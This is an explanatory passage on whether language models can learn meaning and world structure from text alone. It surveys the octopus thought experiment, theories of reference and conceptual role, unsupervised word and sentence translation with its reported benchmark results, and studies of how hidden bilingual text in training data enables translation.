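Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the debate to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their messages. It then cuts the cable and begins to answer one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but then the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, and later asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful help because it has no idea what coconuts or sticks are.

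The story combines two claims. The first, about reference, is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut on a beach. That seems right, at least if nobody has told it what coconuts look like. The second, about learning world structure, is that the octopus would give itself away in a new situation because it couldn't work out what would happen. Language models are evidence against this second claim, since they routinely give sensible advice about building things. Most of the octopus's ignorance comes from having only two people's messages, whereas models have trained on millions of documents that discuss levers, ropes and palm trees. But many current models also train on images and human feedback, so their success doesn't prove that text alone would have been enough.

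The story doesn't count against translation either. If the octopus tapped a second cable that carried German, it might work out that "coconut" corresponds to "Kokosnuss" and still not recognise a coconut. Ramidi and Scharp suggest giving it a camera instead. It could then try to match patterns in its pictures to patterns in the messages, but this would work only if text and images share enough structure.

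*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### What a learner can prove from assertions

Bender and Koller also asked whether anyone could learn what computer programs do by reading only their code. A common reply is that programmers write tests. For example, one line sets x to 3, and the next asserts that x equals 3. Such assertions usually pass, so they show which expressions have the same value. English sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" similarly show that two phrases refer to the same thing.

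In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the limits of this method by giving a learner more help than any text could. The learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and the answer is always correct. After finitely many queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then use the representations to decide whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

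Their first theorem is that this is possible if every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each has the same value as the expression, and records the position of the first that does. "2+2" and "4" get the same position, and "5" gets a different one. The search always ends, because it will reach the expression itself if it finds no match earlier.

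The second theorem is that the task can be impossible if values depend on context. In the counterexample, a programming language has a hidden number m, which may be infinite, and each program checks whether some number n is less than m. The learner must find out when this check is true. Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 500 and 9,000, and the answer is "true" each time. Then m could still be infinite, or it could be 9,001. Any finite list of questions leaves the same doubt, so the learner can always be wrong about some larger n.

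The impossibility depends on letting n grow without limit and allowing no errors. If n has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs to know about m in about log₂ n questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder than code, but prove nothing about them. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea on models trained on an artificial language of logical formulas. The models could consistently compare the formulas' values when each expression kept one value, and did substantially worse when the researchers removed that property.

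This result bears on learning world structure because it shows that assertions can leave part of that structure unsettled. Two languages that agree on every tested case could still differ elsewhere. The result places only a weak limit on a model that just needs to predict well most of the time. Even when the learner succeeds, this does not establish what its strings refer to. It represents "4" as a position in a list of strings, and nothing in the procedure connects that position with four of anything.

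### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which isn't an object anyone can point to, and "aphid-sized accordion", which presumably refers to nothing. Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, or sell and track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We would still call all of these stamps, because their users pay for them to have letters delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" is mostly its conceptual role, or its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery.

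Text contains clues to these roles because people used their concepts in writing it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the roles from text to working out gravity from the Moon's movements. Vafa and colleagues' model weakens the comparison, because it predicted orbits almost perfectly without recovering the law of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so in their view the octopus knows some of what "coconut" means but not all of it, such as what a coconut looks like.

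If conceptual role makes up much of a word's meaning, then matching words by role across languages also matches much of what they mean. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role has traditionally included how concepts combine and what follows from them. Evidence that a model gives similar words similar embeddings therefore covers only part of conceptual role.

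### Words with a history

Two words can also have the same role and refer to different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water in everyday life. Before either planet had chemistry, people on both used "water" in the same ways, but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet. The pattern of use therefore doesn't determine which liquid the word refers to.

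The word's history can decide between them, because H₂O is what people on Earth were talking about when the word came into use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that history may also settle what a language model's words refer to. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who has read only that sentence about Peano and texts it to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Although Luke's only real belief about Peano is wrong, his words refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. A model's training text has the same history, whether or not the model can trace it.

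This answers a narrower question than the one Bender and Koller asked. They doubted that a model could learn the connection between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that the connection may exist. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) stresses the need for such an intention, citing the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a speaker borrows a word's reference by intending to defer to other people. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who refer to things without any clear idea of what a speech community is.

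If reference is this easy to inherit, it is poor evidence of knowledge. Luke refers to Peano and is wrong about him, and a model could do the same.

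## Translation from two unrelated collections of text

Matching words between languages doesn't require deciding what they refer to. If a program can match them using two separate collections of text, one in each language, the collections must share some structure. The cases where it fails help show where that structure comes from.

### Translation as code-breaking

In *Translation* (1949), a memorandum for the Rockefeller Foundation, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed treating an article in Russian as English written in code. His evidence was a wartime story. A mathematician enciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague who knew no Turkish, and didn't know the message was in Turkish, worked on it for a day and reported failure. But the letters the colleague had recovered were the original message, apart from the word breaks and some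 small errors.

Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies and combinations of letters, and concluded that all languages share some statistical properties. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting to one another from tall towers, who could instead go down to a shared basement.

The story supports less than Weaver wanted, because the colleague had undone a cipher but still couldn't read the result. Hutchins (1999), a history of machine translation, attributes the mistake to confusing decipherment with translation, which is easy to do when the same person does both. Unlike a foreign language, a cipher is an exact relabelling. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a similar objection in 1947, when he told Weaver that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for mechanical translation to be very hopeful. The two Russian words for "blue"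 are an example of the problem.

### Aligning two sets of word embeddings

Weaver's idea became practical for words once researchers had embeddings. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the embeddings of different languages form similar shapes, even for languages as distant as English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 words with known translations to learn a mapping from one language's embeddings to the other's, and could then use the mapping to translate other words.

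Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did without the known pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. Train embeddings for each language separately. They used Wikipedia, gave each word a list of 300 numbers, and kept the 200,000 most frequent words.
2. Find a rough rotation that lays one cloud of points over the other. A small network, the discriminator, learns to classify points as rotated words of the first language or words of the second. Training adjusts the rotation to make the discriminator fail. This step compares whole clouds and pairs no individual words.
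3. Refine the rotation. Collect the frequent words that are now each other's nearest neighbours, treat these pairs as a dictionary, and compute the rotation that fits them best.
4. Translate every other word as its nearest neighbour in the second language.

A rotation leaves all the distances among English words unchanged, so it can line up the two patterns but can't force a fit by distorting one of them. (Strictly, the method also allows reflections.)

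An invented example with two numbers per word shows how the steps work.

| English word | Position | After a quarter turn | German word | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | Hund | (−1, 4) |
| cat | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | Katze | (0, 4) |
| milk | (1, −4) | (4, 1) | Milch | (4, 1) |
| cream | (0, −3) | (3, 0) | Sahne | (2, 0) |

Positions can't be compared across the two languages because training on each starts from random numbers, so it is a coincidence that "dog" and *Milch* are both at (4, 1). The distances between words can be compared. "Dog" and "cat" are 1.4 apart, "cat" and "milk" 4.5, and "dog" and "milk" 5.8. The corresponding German distances are 1.0, 5.0 and 5.8. In both languages, the words for dog and cat are closest together and the words for dog and milk are farthest apart, so the distances alone are enough to match each English word to its German translation.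 Rotating the English points a quarter turn anticlockwise places them almost exactly over the German ones.

Suppose that the first three pairs now serve as the dictionary. Step 3 is known as the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Put the English positions in the columns of a matrix X and the German ones in the columns of Y. The best rotation is

W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

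Each entry of YXᵀ is the sum, over the three pairs, of one German coordinate times one English coordinate. For the second German coordinate and the first English one, the sum is 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 29. The whole matrix has rows (0, −17) and (29, 0). A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Here the stretches are 29 and 17, and leaving them out gives W, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). W is the quarter turn, which moves any point (a, b) to (−b, a).

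Leaving out the stretch gives the best fit. Rotation doesn't change the lengths of the English lists, so the total squared distance is smallest when the total dot product of the turned English points with their German partners is largest. That total can't exceed the sum of the stretches, 29 + 17 = 46, and this rotation reaches 46 (17 for the dog, 12 for the cat and 17 for the milk).

The rotation was calculated without the word "cream", but it still moves "cream" to (3, 0), where the nearest German word is *Sahne*, a correct translation.

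In 300 dimensions there is a further difficulty, because some words, called hubs, are near neighbours of a great many others. Conneau and colleagues therefore corrected the similarity of each pair:

corrected similarity = 2 × cos(Wx, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and each r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. The correction raised English-to-Spanish accuracy from 79.1% to 81.7%.

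The method was tested on 1,500 words per language pair and compared with the same procedure using a 5,000-word dictionary. The figures are the percentages of words for which the top choice was a correct translation.

| From English to | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Spanish | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| German | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 42.7 |
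| Esperanto | 28.2 | 29.3 |

Choosing at random among 200,000 words would almost never succeed, so even the result for Chinese is strong evidence of common structure. But accuracy is much lower for Russian and Chinese even with a dictionary. The difficulty there is partly that no rotation fits very well, and not just that the program fails to find it. (The Esperanto scores are low partly because the reference dictionary ignored multiple meanings.)

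### From words to sentences

A dictionary alone produces clumsy translations. In late 2017, two papers published within weeks of each other described systems that translate whole sentences: *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) and *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017). Each system has an encoder, which turns a sentence in either language into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a sentence in a chosen language. Both systems combine two kinds of training.

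The first is denoising. Lample and colleagues dropped each word of a real sentence with a probability of 10% and moved the others by up to three places, then trained the system to restore the original. Without the noise, the system only learns to copy, but restoring the sentence teaches it what a well-formed French or English sentence is like.

The second is back-translation. The system translates a real French sentence into English, probably badly, and then trains to recover the original French from that English. Because the target is always a real sentence, the system trains to produce good French even from poor English. The same procedure runs in the other direction, and the training data improves as the translations improve.

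Lample and colleagues began by translating word by word, using a dictionary built with Conneau and colleagues' method. This turned *une femme aux cheveux roses* into "a woman at hair roses". After one round of training, the translation was "a woman at glasses", and after three it was "a woman with pink hair". On news text from English to French, the BLEU score rose from 6.3 for word-by-word translation to 15.1 after three rounds. The same network scored 28.0 when trained on the full parallel data, and it needed about 100,000 translated sentence pairs to match the unsupervised result.

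Back-translation alone doesn't determine which sentences have the same meaning. A system that translated "cat" as *Hund* and *Hund* as "cat" would still recover every original sentence. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, showed this with two toy languages, one of lowercase letters and the other of capitals. A system can get back to the original either by changing the case each time, as intended, or by copying the letter unchanged. The training loss fell to zero in every trial, but the system learned to change the case in all ten trials when each letter and its capital started with the same embedding, and in only two when they started with different embeddings.

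Translation quality therefore depends heavily on the starting dictionary. Lample and colleagues used it both to set the initial embeddings and to make the first translations. On a set of image captions, their system scored 27.5 when translating from English to French. Removing either use of the dictionary lowered the score by about two points, and removing both lowered it to 8.8.

Scores for translation from French to English rose quickly, from 15.6 for Artetxe and colleagues' system in 2017 to 33.2 for a successor system by 2019. However, the conditions were favourable, because French and English are related languages that share much vocabulary, and both collections consisted of news.

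### When the collections are about different things

If translation depends on the two collections sharing a subject, it should fail when their subjects differ. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, tested this with United Nations documents, which exist in several languages, and ordinary web pages. They measured translation quality on news text using BLEU.

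| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| UN documents with their translations | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| The same documents, with the pairing removed | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in French or Russian, web pages in English | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Removing the pairing lowered the score by only a few points, and so did using different documents. Changing the kind of English text lowered it by more than 20. A French system trained on web pages in both languages scored 22.4 with less than half as much text, so the web pages themselves did not cause the larger drop.

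A second run of the mismatched French system scored 17.4 instead of 3.9. Marchisio and colleagues traced the difference to the dictionary step. The dictionary was almost entirely wrong in five of ten runs and about 15% to 17% correct in the other five. The two collections therefore still had something in common, which the program found about half the time. Even then, the translations scored about ten points lower than with matching text. All the Russian runs failed.

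Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of system. Trained on news in both languages, it scored 23.3 from German to English. Replacing the German news with UN documents reduced the score to 11.5, and replacing it with miscellaneous web pages reduced it to 18.4. In another experiment, a system trained on 28.6 million sentences of Chinese news from 1995 to 2008, along with English news from 2014 to 2017, scored 1.9 from English to Chinese. One trained on only 1.7 million Chinese sentences from 2008 to 2018 scored 15.1. The older collection would have described different people and events, but it also came from traditional news agencies instead of websites, so its style may have mattered as much as its dates.

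Conneau and colleagues had already held the language constant by aligning two sets of English word embeddings. The match was perfect when both sets came from Wikipedia, but worse when one came from news agency reports instead, particularly for rare words. Apart from differences in style, every word had the same conventional meaning in both collections, so the poorer match must have come mostly from what the writers discussed and how they discussed it.

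These results support the idea that the method depends on what the texts describe. They also show that it relies on writers' choices of topic at least as much as on the world itself, since the world was the same for the UN documents and the web pages. Wikipedia suits the method especially well because its editions cover many of the same subjects in a similar style. When Conneau and colleagues replaced general web text with Wikipedia, English-to-Italian accuracy rose from 45.1% to 66.2%, mostly because of the change of text.

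Even with a common topic, words used in the same way are hard to tell apart. When one of Kim and colleagues' weaker German systems translated a headline about Munich in 1856 and four maps (*vier Karten*) that change one's view of the city, its output began "Austrailia 1856: Eight things". The translation kept the date but replaced Munich with another place, a misspelt Australia, and four with another number, eight. Number words are nearly interchangeable in text, which is a near-symmetry of the kind that left the ring road with 24 possible matchings.

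### When the languages are far apart

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried Conneau and colleagues' method on more languages and found that its accuracy depends heavily on how different the two languages are. This difference wouldn't matter if the embeddings reflected only what texts describe. Søgaard and colleagues also tried starting from words spelled identically in both languages, such as many names, instead of from the discriminator's rough rotation. The table gives the percentage of words translated correctly.

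| From English to | No anchors | Identical spellings as anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |

English and Finnish embeddings have some structure in common, but the discriminator usually failed to find it, which is why the scores are near zero. With a few anchors to start from, the same embeddings yielded a correct translation for more than a quarter of the words (second column). About one run in ten also succeeded without anchors, with scores roughly equal to those for Turkish.

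Bad searching can't explain the whole difference, because Finnish with anchors still did far worse than Spanish without them. A shortage of text can't explain it either, since a collection of 1.7 billion Finnish words also gave zero. The likelier cause is grammar. Finnish often uses endings where English uses prepositions, so *talossa* means "in the house" and *talosta* means "out of the house". The contexts of the single English word "house" are spread over many Finnish words, each with its own embedding. The grammar therefore changes which words occur near each other, even when both languages describe the same houses. Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related and have similar endings, could be aligned without anchors at 29.6%.

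Even for close languages, the embeddings have only roughly the same shape, so linguistic conventions do affect them. Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbour and compared the resulting networks for ten samples of common English nouns and their Spanish translations. Only one sample gave the same network in both languages. Across language pairs, a looser measure of the networks' similarity correlated strongly with translation accuracy (about 0.89).

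The method can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with language. When Søgaard and colleagues made the English embeddings with one standard algorithm and the Spanish ones with another, accuracy fell from 81.9% to zero, although the algorithms learn from the same sort of counts. (Researchers have since managed to translate between the embeddings of quite different models.)

For whole sentences, Kim and colleagues compared ordinary training on translated pairs with unsupervised training in five languages.

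| Into English from | Trained on translations | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 23.8 |
| Russian | 29.1 | 12.0 |
| Chinese | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| Kazakh | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Gujarati | 9.9 | 0.6 |

Some of this apparent effect of distance comes from mismatched topics. The Chinese collection was mostly older news, and the score rose from 1.5 to 5.4 with a smaller, more recent collection. The Kazakh text came largely from Wikipedia and the web, while the English was all news. Distant languages often have this disadvantage too, because their speakers write about different things and less of their writing is online. For Sinhala and Nepali, which combine all these difficulties, Marchisio and colleagues got scores of 0.2 and 0.4.

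Translated text is also far more useful than untranslated text. With back-translation, 50,000 translated sentence pairs for German and English, or 20,000 for Russian and English, were enough to beat a system trained on 100 million untranslated sentences in each language. Kim and colleagues concluded that unsupervised translation was useless in practice for the languages that would benefit most from it.

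### How much the anchors do

Some of the successes attributed to unrelated text relied on symbols the two languages shared. Artetxe and colleagues aligned their embeddings by starting from numerals, since "1984" is the same string in French and English. Many later systems split words into pieces from a single vocabulary for both languages, so a name or borrowed word can have the same pieces in both. This helps translation between German and English much more than translation between languages with different alphabets.

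Anchors aren't always necessary, however. Conneau and colleagues' embeddings came from text without digits, and their method ignores spelling. The older method that starts from numerals failed for every language pair on the same embeddings.

To build its first dictionary, a later program called VecMap lists each word's similarities to all other words in the same language and sorts them from highest to lowest. The sorted list doesn't show which word each similarity belongs to, so it can be compared with lists from another language. VecMap pairs each word with the word in the other language whose list is most alike, then repeatedly improves the rotation and the dictionary. Most of the first pairs may be wrong, as long as they are good enough for the program to improve on. Marchisio and colleagues used VecMap, so their results with matching text didn't depend on a starting list of numerals or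 shared spellings.

Anchors thus matter most where the match is poor. They added less than one point for Spanish and about 43 points for Greek.

### Unsupervised translation in 2026

Newer systems start from language models already trained on a great deal of text. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) used small open models and scored the translations with chrF, which compares sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Starting from a model that could already handle both English and French, they reached about 51 into French and 53 into English. Starting from a model with little ability in Polish, and training it on 100,000 Polish sentences, they reached about 17 into Polish and 20 into English.

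Back-translation from a weak start failed in two ways. Some models copied the input, as in Kim and colleagues' toy example. Others produced almost the same sentence whatever the input, which made the next round of training data useless. Aharon and colleagues prevented both by pairing 2% of the training sentences with random sentences in the other language. The model learns nothing about meaning from these pairs, but it learns which language to write in.

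They then trained ten models on the same pair of languages, each with a different third language, and averaged the predictions of groups of these models to produce joint translations. Training the individual models on these translations raised scores by an average of 1.7 points out of English and 0.67 into English. The gains are small, and Aharon and colleagues still describe the approach as fragile.

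What counts as unsupervised is also harder to say now. Ordinary web text includes some translated pages, so a pretrained model has probably seen parallel data. Even a tiny amount may matter. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that removing bilingual documents, about 2% of the training text, reduced average translation scores from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. For every language, the sentences that Aharon and colleagues added came from European Parliament debates, so the topics matched as well.

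### A theory of translation for whales

Whales presumably communicate about different topics than people do. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked whether translation could work when the two collections differ in both topic and grammar. They define a correct translation as what a mermaid fluent in English and in sperm whale communication would say. If English has no word for something, she might translate it only as "something about echolocation".

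Their method needs a set of candidate translators and a language model that scores how plausible an English text is, perhaps after someone has given it a description of whale life. Each candidate translates the same m recordings, and the best candidate is the one with the lowest total

Σ log₂ (1 / probability of the translation)

This is prediction loss again, summed over the translations. Suppose a whale reports seeing many sea turtles at the reef, and one translator always renders "reef" as "ocean basin". GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave the correct version of a short passage a probability of about 10⁻²² and the consistently wrong one about 10⁻²⁵. The mistake adds about 10 bits of loss, even though both versions are equally grammatical. Goldwasser and colleagues presume that GPT-3 had learned that turtles don't live deep in the ocean. Over many passages, such penalties would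 rule out the bad translator.

The theory assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates, that no candidate gives two different texts the same translation, and that the language model never assigns zero probability to a correct translation. Goldwasser and colleagues work out how much text is needed for two simplified kinds of language.

In the first kind, every sentence states that one animal eats another. One example has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones, which say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does so in English, so *siarc* means "shark". *Eog* appears with *siarc*, as "salmon" does with "sharks", so it means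 "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*. These matches also show that Welsh puts the verb first.

In general, suppose that the source language has r animals, English has n, and each source animal eats d others on average. The two languages agree about who eats whom to a degree α, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none beyond chance. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

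log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

More recordings reduce the second term but not the first, which comes from animals with similar places in the food web. Only more facts about each animal, or more agreement, can distinguish those animals. If agreement halves, keeping the first term the same takes four times as many facts per animal. The theory thus predicts that richer languages are easier to translate, provided that they build sentences from reusable parts. Goldwasser and colleagues saw this effect in simulations, though with English vocabularies of only ten words.

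The second kind of language has no internal structure at all. Here the common ground is nonsense. A random fraction α of all possible texts is impossible in both languages, as "I died 3 times tomorrow" might be. If |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |T| is roughly the number of texts in the source language, the error is at most a constant times

log |Θ| / (α × the smaller of m and |T|)

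They also proved that no method can do better than this in general, apart from the constant. The numerator is the number of bits it takes to specify a translator. Learning from correct translations would give a similar formula without α, so if a tenth of texts are nonsense in both languages, learning without translations takes roughly ten times as many examples. A translator can also be much simpler than a language model, because it doesn't need to encode facts that are already in the source text, such as that calves nurse from their mothers and not their fathers.

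The failures with mismatched topics don't contradict this theory. Those systems were designed to make two whole collections coincide, whereas the theory only requires that correct translations be plausible English, even if people rarely write about whales. But the theory depends on strong assumptions, including that shared nonsense is distributed at random, so that a wrong translator will eventually produce some. It also covers only how much text is enough. It doesn't address the difficulty of finding the best translator, and the runs with Finnish and with mismatched French often failed at that step.

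Nobody has a correct translation of sperm whale communication to check a new one against. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent and mutually consistent translations would be a good sign that a translator is accurate, but they also describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

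## What models trained on several languages share between them

Unsupervised translation systems used special methods to match two collections of text, such as rotating embeddings and back-translation. An ordinary language model is only trained to predict web text in many languages, yet it can then translate between them on request. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, did this well, particularly into English, though nobody had deliberately given it any translations. But the web contains many translated pages, so PaLM may have learned to translate from those rather than by detecting that two languages describe the same things.

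### Translations hidden in web text

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's 780 billion training tokens for passages that mix English with any of 44 other languages. A program labelled the language of each token and picked out passages with a long enough run in each of two languages. The researchers then compared embeddings of the sentences within each passage, counted close matches as translations, and found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs. Only 0.34% of passages contained such a pair, but each of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs, and French had over three million.

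These pairs are good enough to learn from. A translation system trained only on the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU into English, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection. Lample and colleagues' unsupervised French system was about as good as one trained on 100,000 pairs, and PaLM had more than thirty times that many.

Most bilingual text contains no translations. In a sample of 100 English–French passages, 20 contained translations and 20 had looser matches, such as an English summary of a French book. Another 24 had unrelated text in the two languages on the same page. The rest mostly contained foreign names and titles, or conversations that switched between languages.

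PaLM also seems to have learned from the web how people label translations. A translation prompt usually has "English:" before the sentence and "French:" where the translation should go. When Briakou and colleagues used labels in the target language instead, such as "Français:", scores for translation out of English rose by about 14 points on chrF, a character-based measure. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the requested language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%.

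Languages with more text in PaLM's training data also have more hidden translations, with a correlation of 0.94. PaLM would therefore translate French better than Khmer whether its ability came from the amount of text or from the translations, so comparing languages can't show how much the translations contribute. Separating the two explanations requires removing the translations and training again.

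### Training without bilingual documents

Shao and colleagues did this with models of 1.35 billion parameters. For each of three pairs of languages (English with German, Spanish or French), they collected 60 billion tokens of web text per language. To find the bilingual documents, they estimated the share of each document in each language and computed the entropy of those shares, which is zero if the document uses only one language. They set the entropy threshold low enough to catch documents with only a percent or two of their text in the second language. They then checked the candidates with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, and confirmed about 2% of the collection as bilingual.

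It also sorted these documents by type. Parallel documents, 14% of the total, give the same content in both languages. Many are dictionaries, Airbnb listings or doctoral theses with two abstracts. Mixed-language documents (72%) use the two languages for different but related content, as when an English article quotes a French song. The other 14% combine unrelated content by accident, as when an English page about forest fires includes a French notice about Flash Player.

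Shao and colleagues trained four models from scratch for each pair of languages. The first was trained on all the text, the second on the text without bilingual documents, the third with only the parallel documents put back, and the fourth with only the mixed-language documents put back. The table gives their BLEU scores.

| Direction | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel ones put back | Mixed-language ones put back |
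|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average, as published | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The rows actually average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8 in the last three columns, which doesn't change the pattern. Parallel documents make up only about 0.3% of the text, yet putting them back restored most of the lost score. Mixed-language text raised every Spanish and French score by three to eight points. Shao and colleagues call its effect minimal, which is right for German but not for the other two languages.

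The model trained without bilingual documents could still translate roughly, which suggests that reading translations is not the only reason models can translate. Its score of 15.3 from French to English is poor but far from zero, and it was trained only to predict text. The prompts included five example translations, which can show a model what the task is but can't supply a vocabulary. The model must have got its vocabulary from separate French and English texts, from words that the two languages spell alike, or from bilingual text that the filter missed.

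In 1,000 translations from English to German, the model trained on all the text answered in German 86.6% of the time. The model trained without bilingual documents did so only 43.6% of the time, and most of its other answers repeated the English. So part of the collapse is a failure to switch languages, which need not mean that the model couldn't match the words. Aharon and colleagues' small models had a similar problem, and random sentence pairs were enough to fix it.

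The answers that were in German were also worse, though it isn't clear by how much. The main text of the paper gives 7.7 BLEU without bilingual documents and 17.4 with all the text, while a table caption gives 18.5 and 25.1. The lower figures fit the overall scores better. If 43.6% of answers score 7.7 and the rest score nothing, the total is about 3.4, not far from the 5.0 in the table above, whereas the caption's figure would give about 8.1. (This is only a rough check, because BLEU scores don't average in this way.)

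Shao and colleagues read 100 of the German answers and found that they usually kept who did what but lost details. One answer left out "immediately" from "The students should receive a grant immediately", and another described a hero to "his kids and his wife" as a hero to his family and his wife.

### Matching sentences but not words

Measurements inside the models show the same pattern. Shao and colleagues ran 3,000 sentences and their translations through each model and recorded its internal activity. They checked how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation, and did the same for 2,000 word pairs from a bilingual dictionary.

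| Layer (of 24) | Sentences, all text | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all text | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Using representations from the middle of the network, a model that had read no bilingual documents matched 92.5% of sentences across two languages, compared with one in 3,000 by guessing. Because a single network had learned both languages, they lined up without the kind of rotation that Conneau and colleagues had to search for to align two sets of embeddings.

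This is some of the best evidence that training to predict text is enough by itself to make a model represent different languages similarly, but it may overstate how much meaning the languages share. The sentences come from a standard translation test set, and a name or a date could be enough to identify one among 3,000. German, Spanish and French also share an alphabet and many word stems with English. Single dictionary words offer fewer such clues, and the damage was in word matching.

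Scores on the other tests in the study hardly changed. When models answered a question in one language about a passage in another, the share of exactly right answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. When the answer was in the same language as the passage, it rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. Scores on tests of reasoning and general understanding mostly stayed within a point or two. Shao and colleagues conclude that models don't need bilingual text to understand across languages.

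The reasoning tests are weak support for that. Each test used one language at a time, so a model could do equally well with separate knowledge of English and German. Many scores were also close to chance. On a test that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, where guessing would be right about half the time, the German models scored 52% with or without bilingual documents. Removing those documents could hardly have lowered a score that was already near chance.

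### How the effect changes with size

The models in Shao and colleagues' study are small, and all four languages are European. Briakou and colleagues had earlier used larger models and more languages. They trained scaled-down versions of PaLM, with one and eight billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens each. They replaced the passages containing translations with other bilingual text, then all bilingual text with text in single languages, and finally everything with English text. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English, with no examples in the prompt. The first group of languages is French, German, Spanish and Italian. The second has eleven languages with less text, including Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Korean.

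| Training text | 1 billion parameters, first group | 8 billion, first group | 8 billion, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 | 13.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 10.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 11.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

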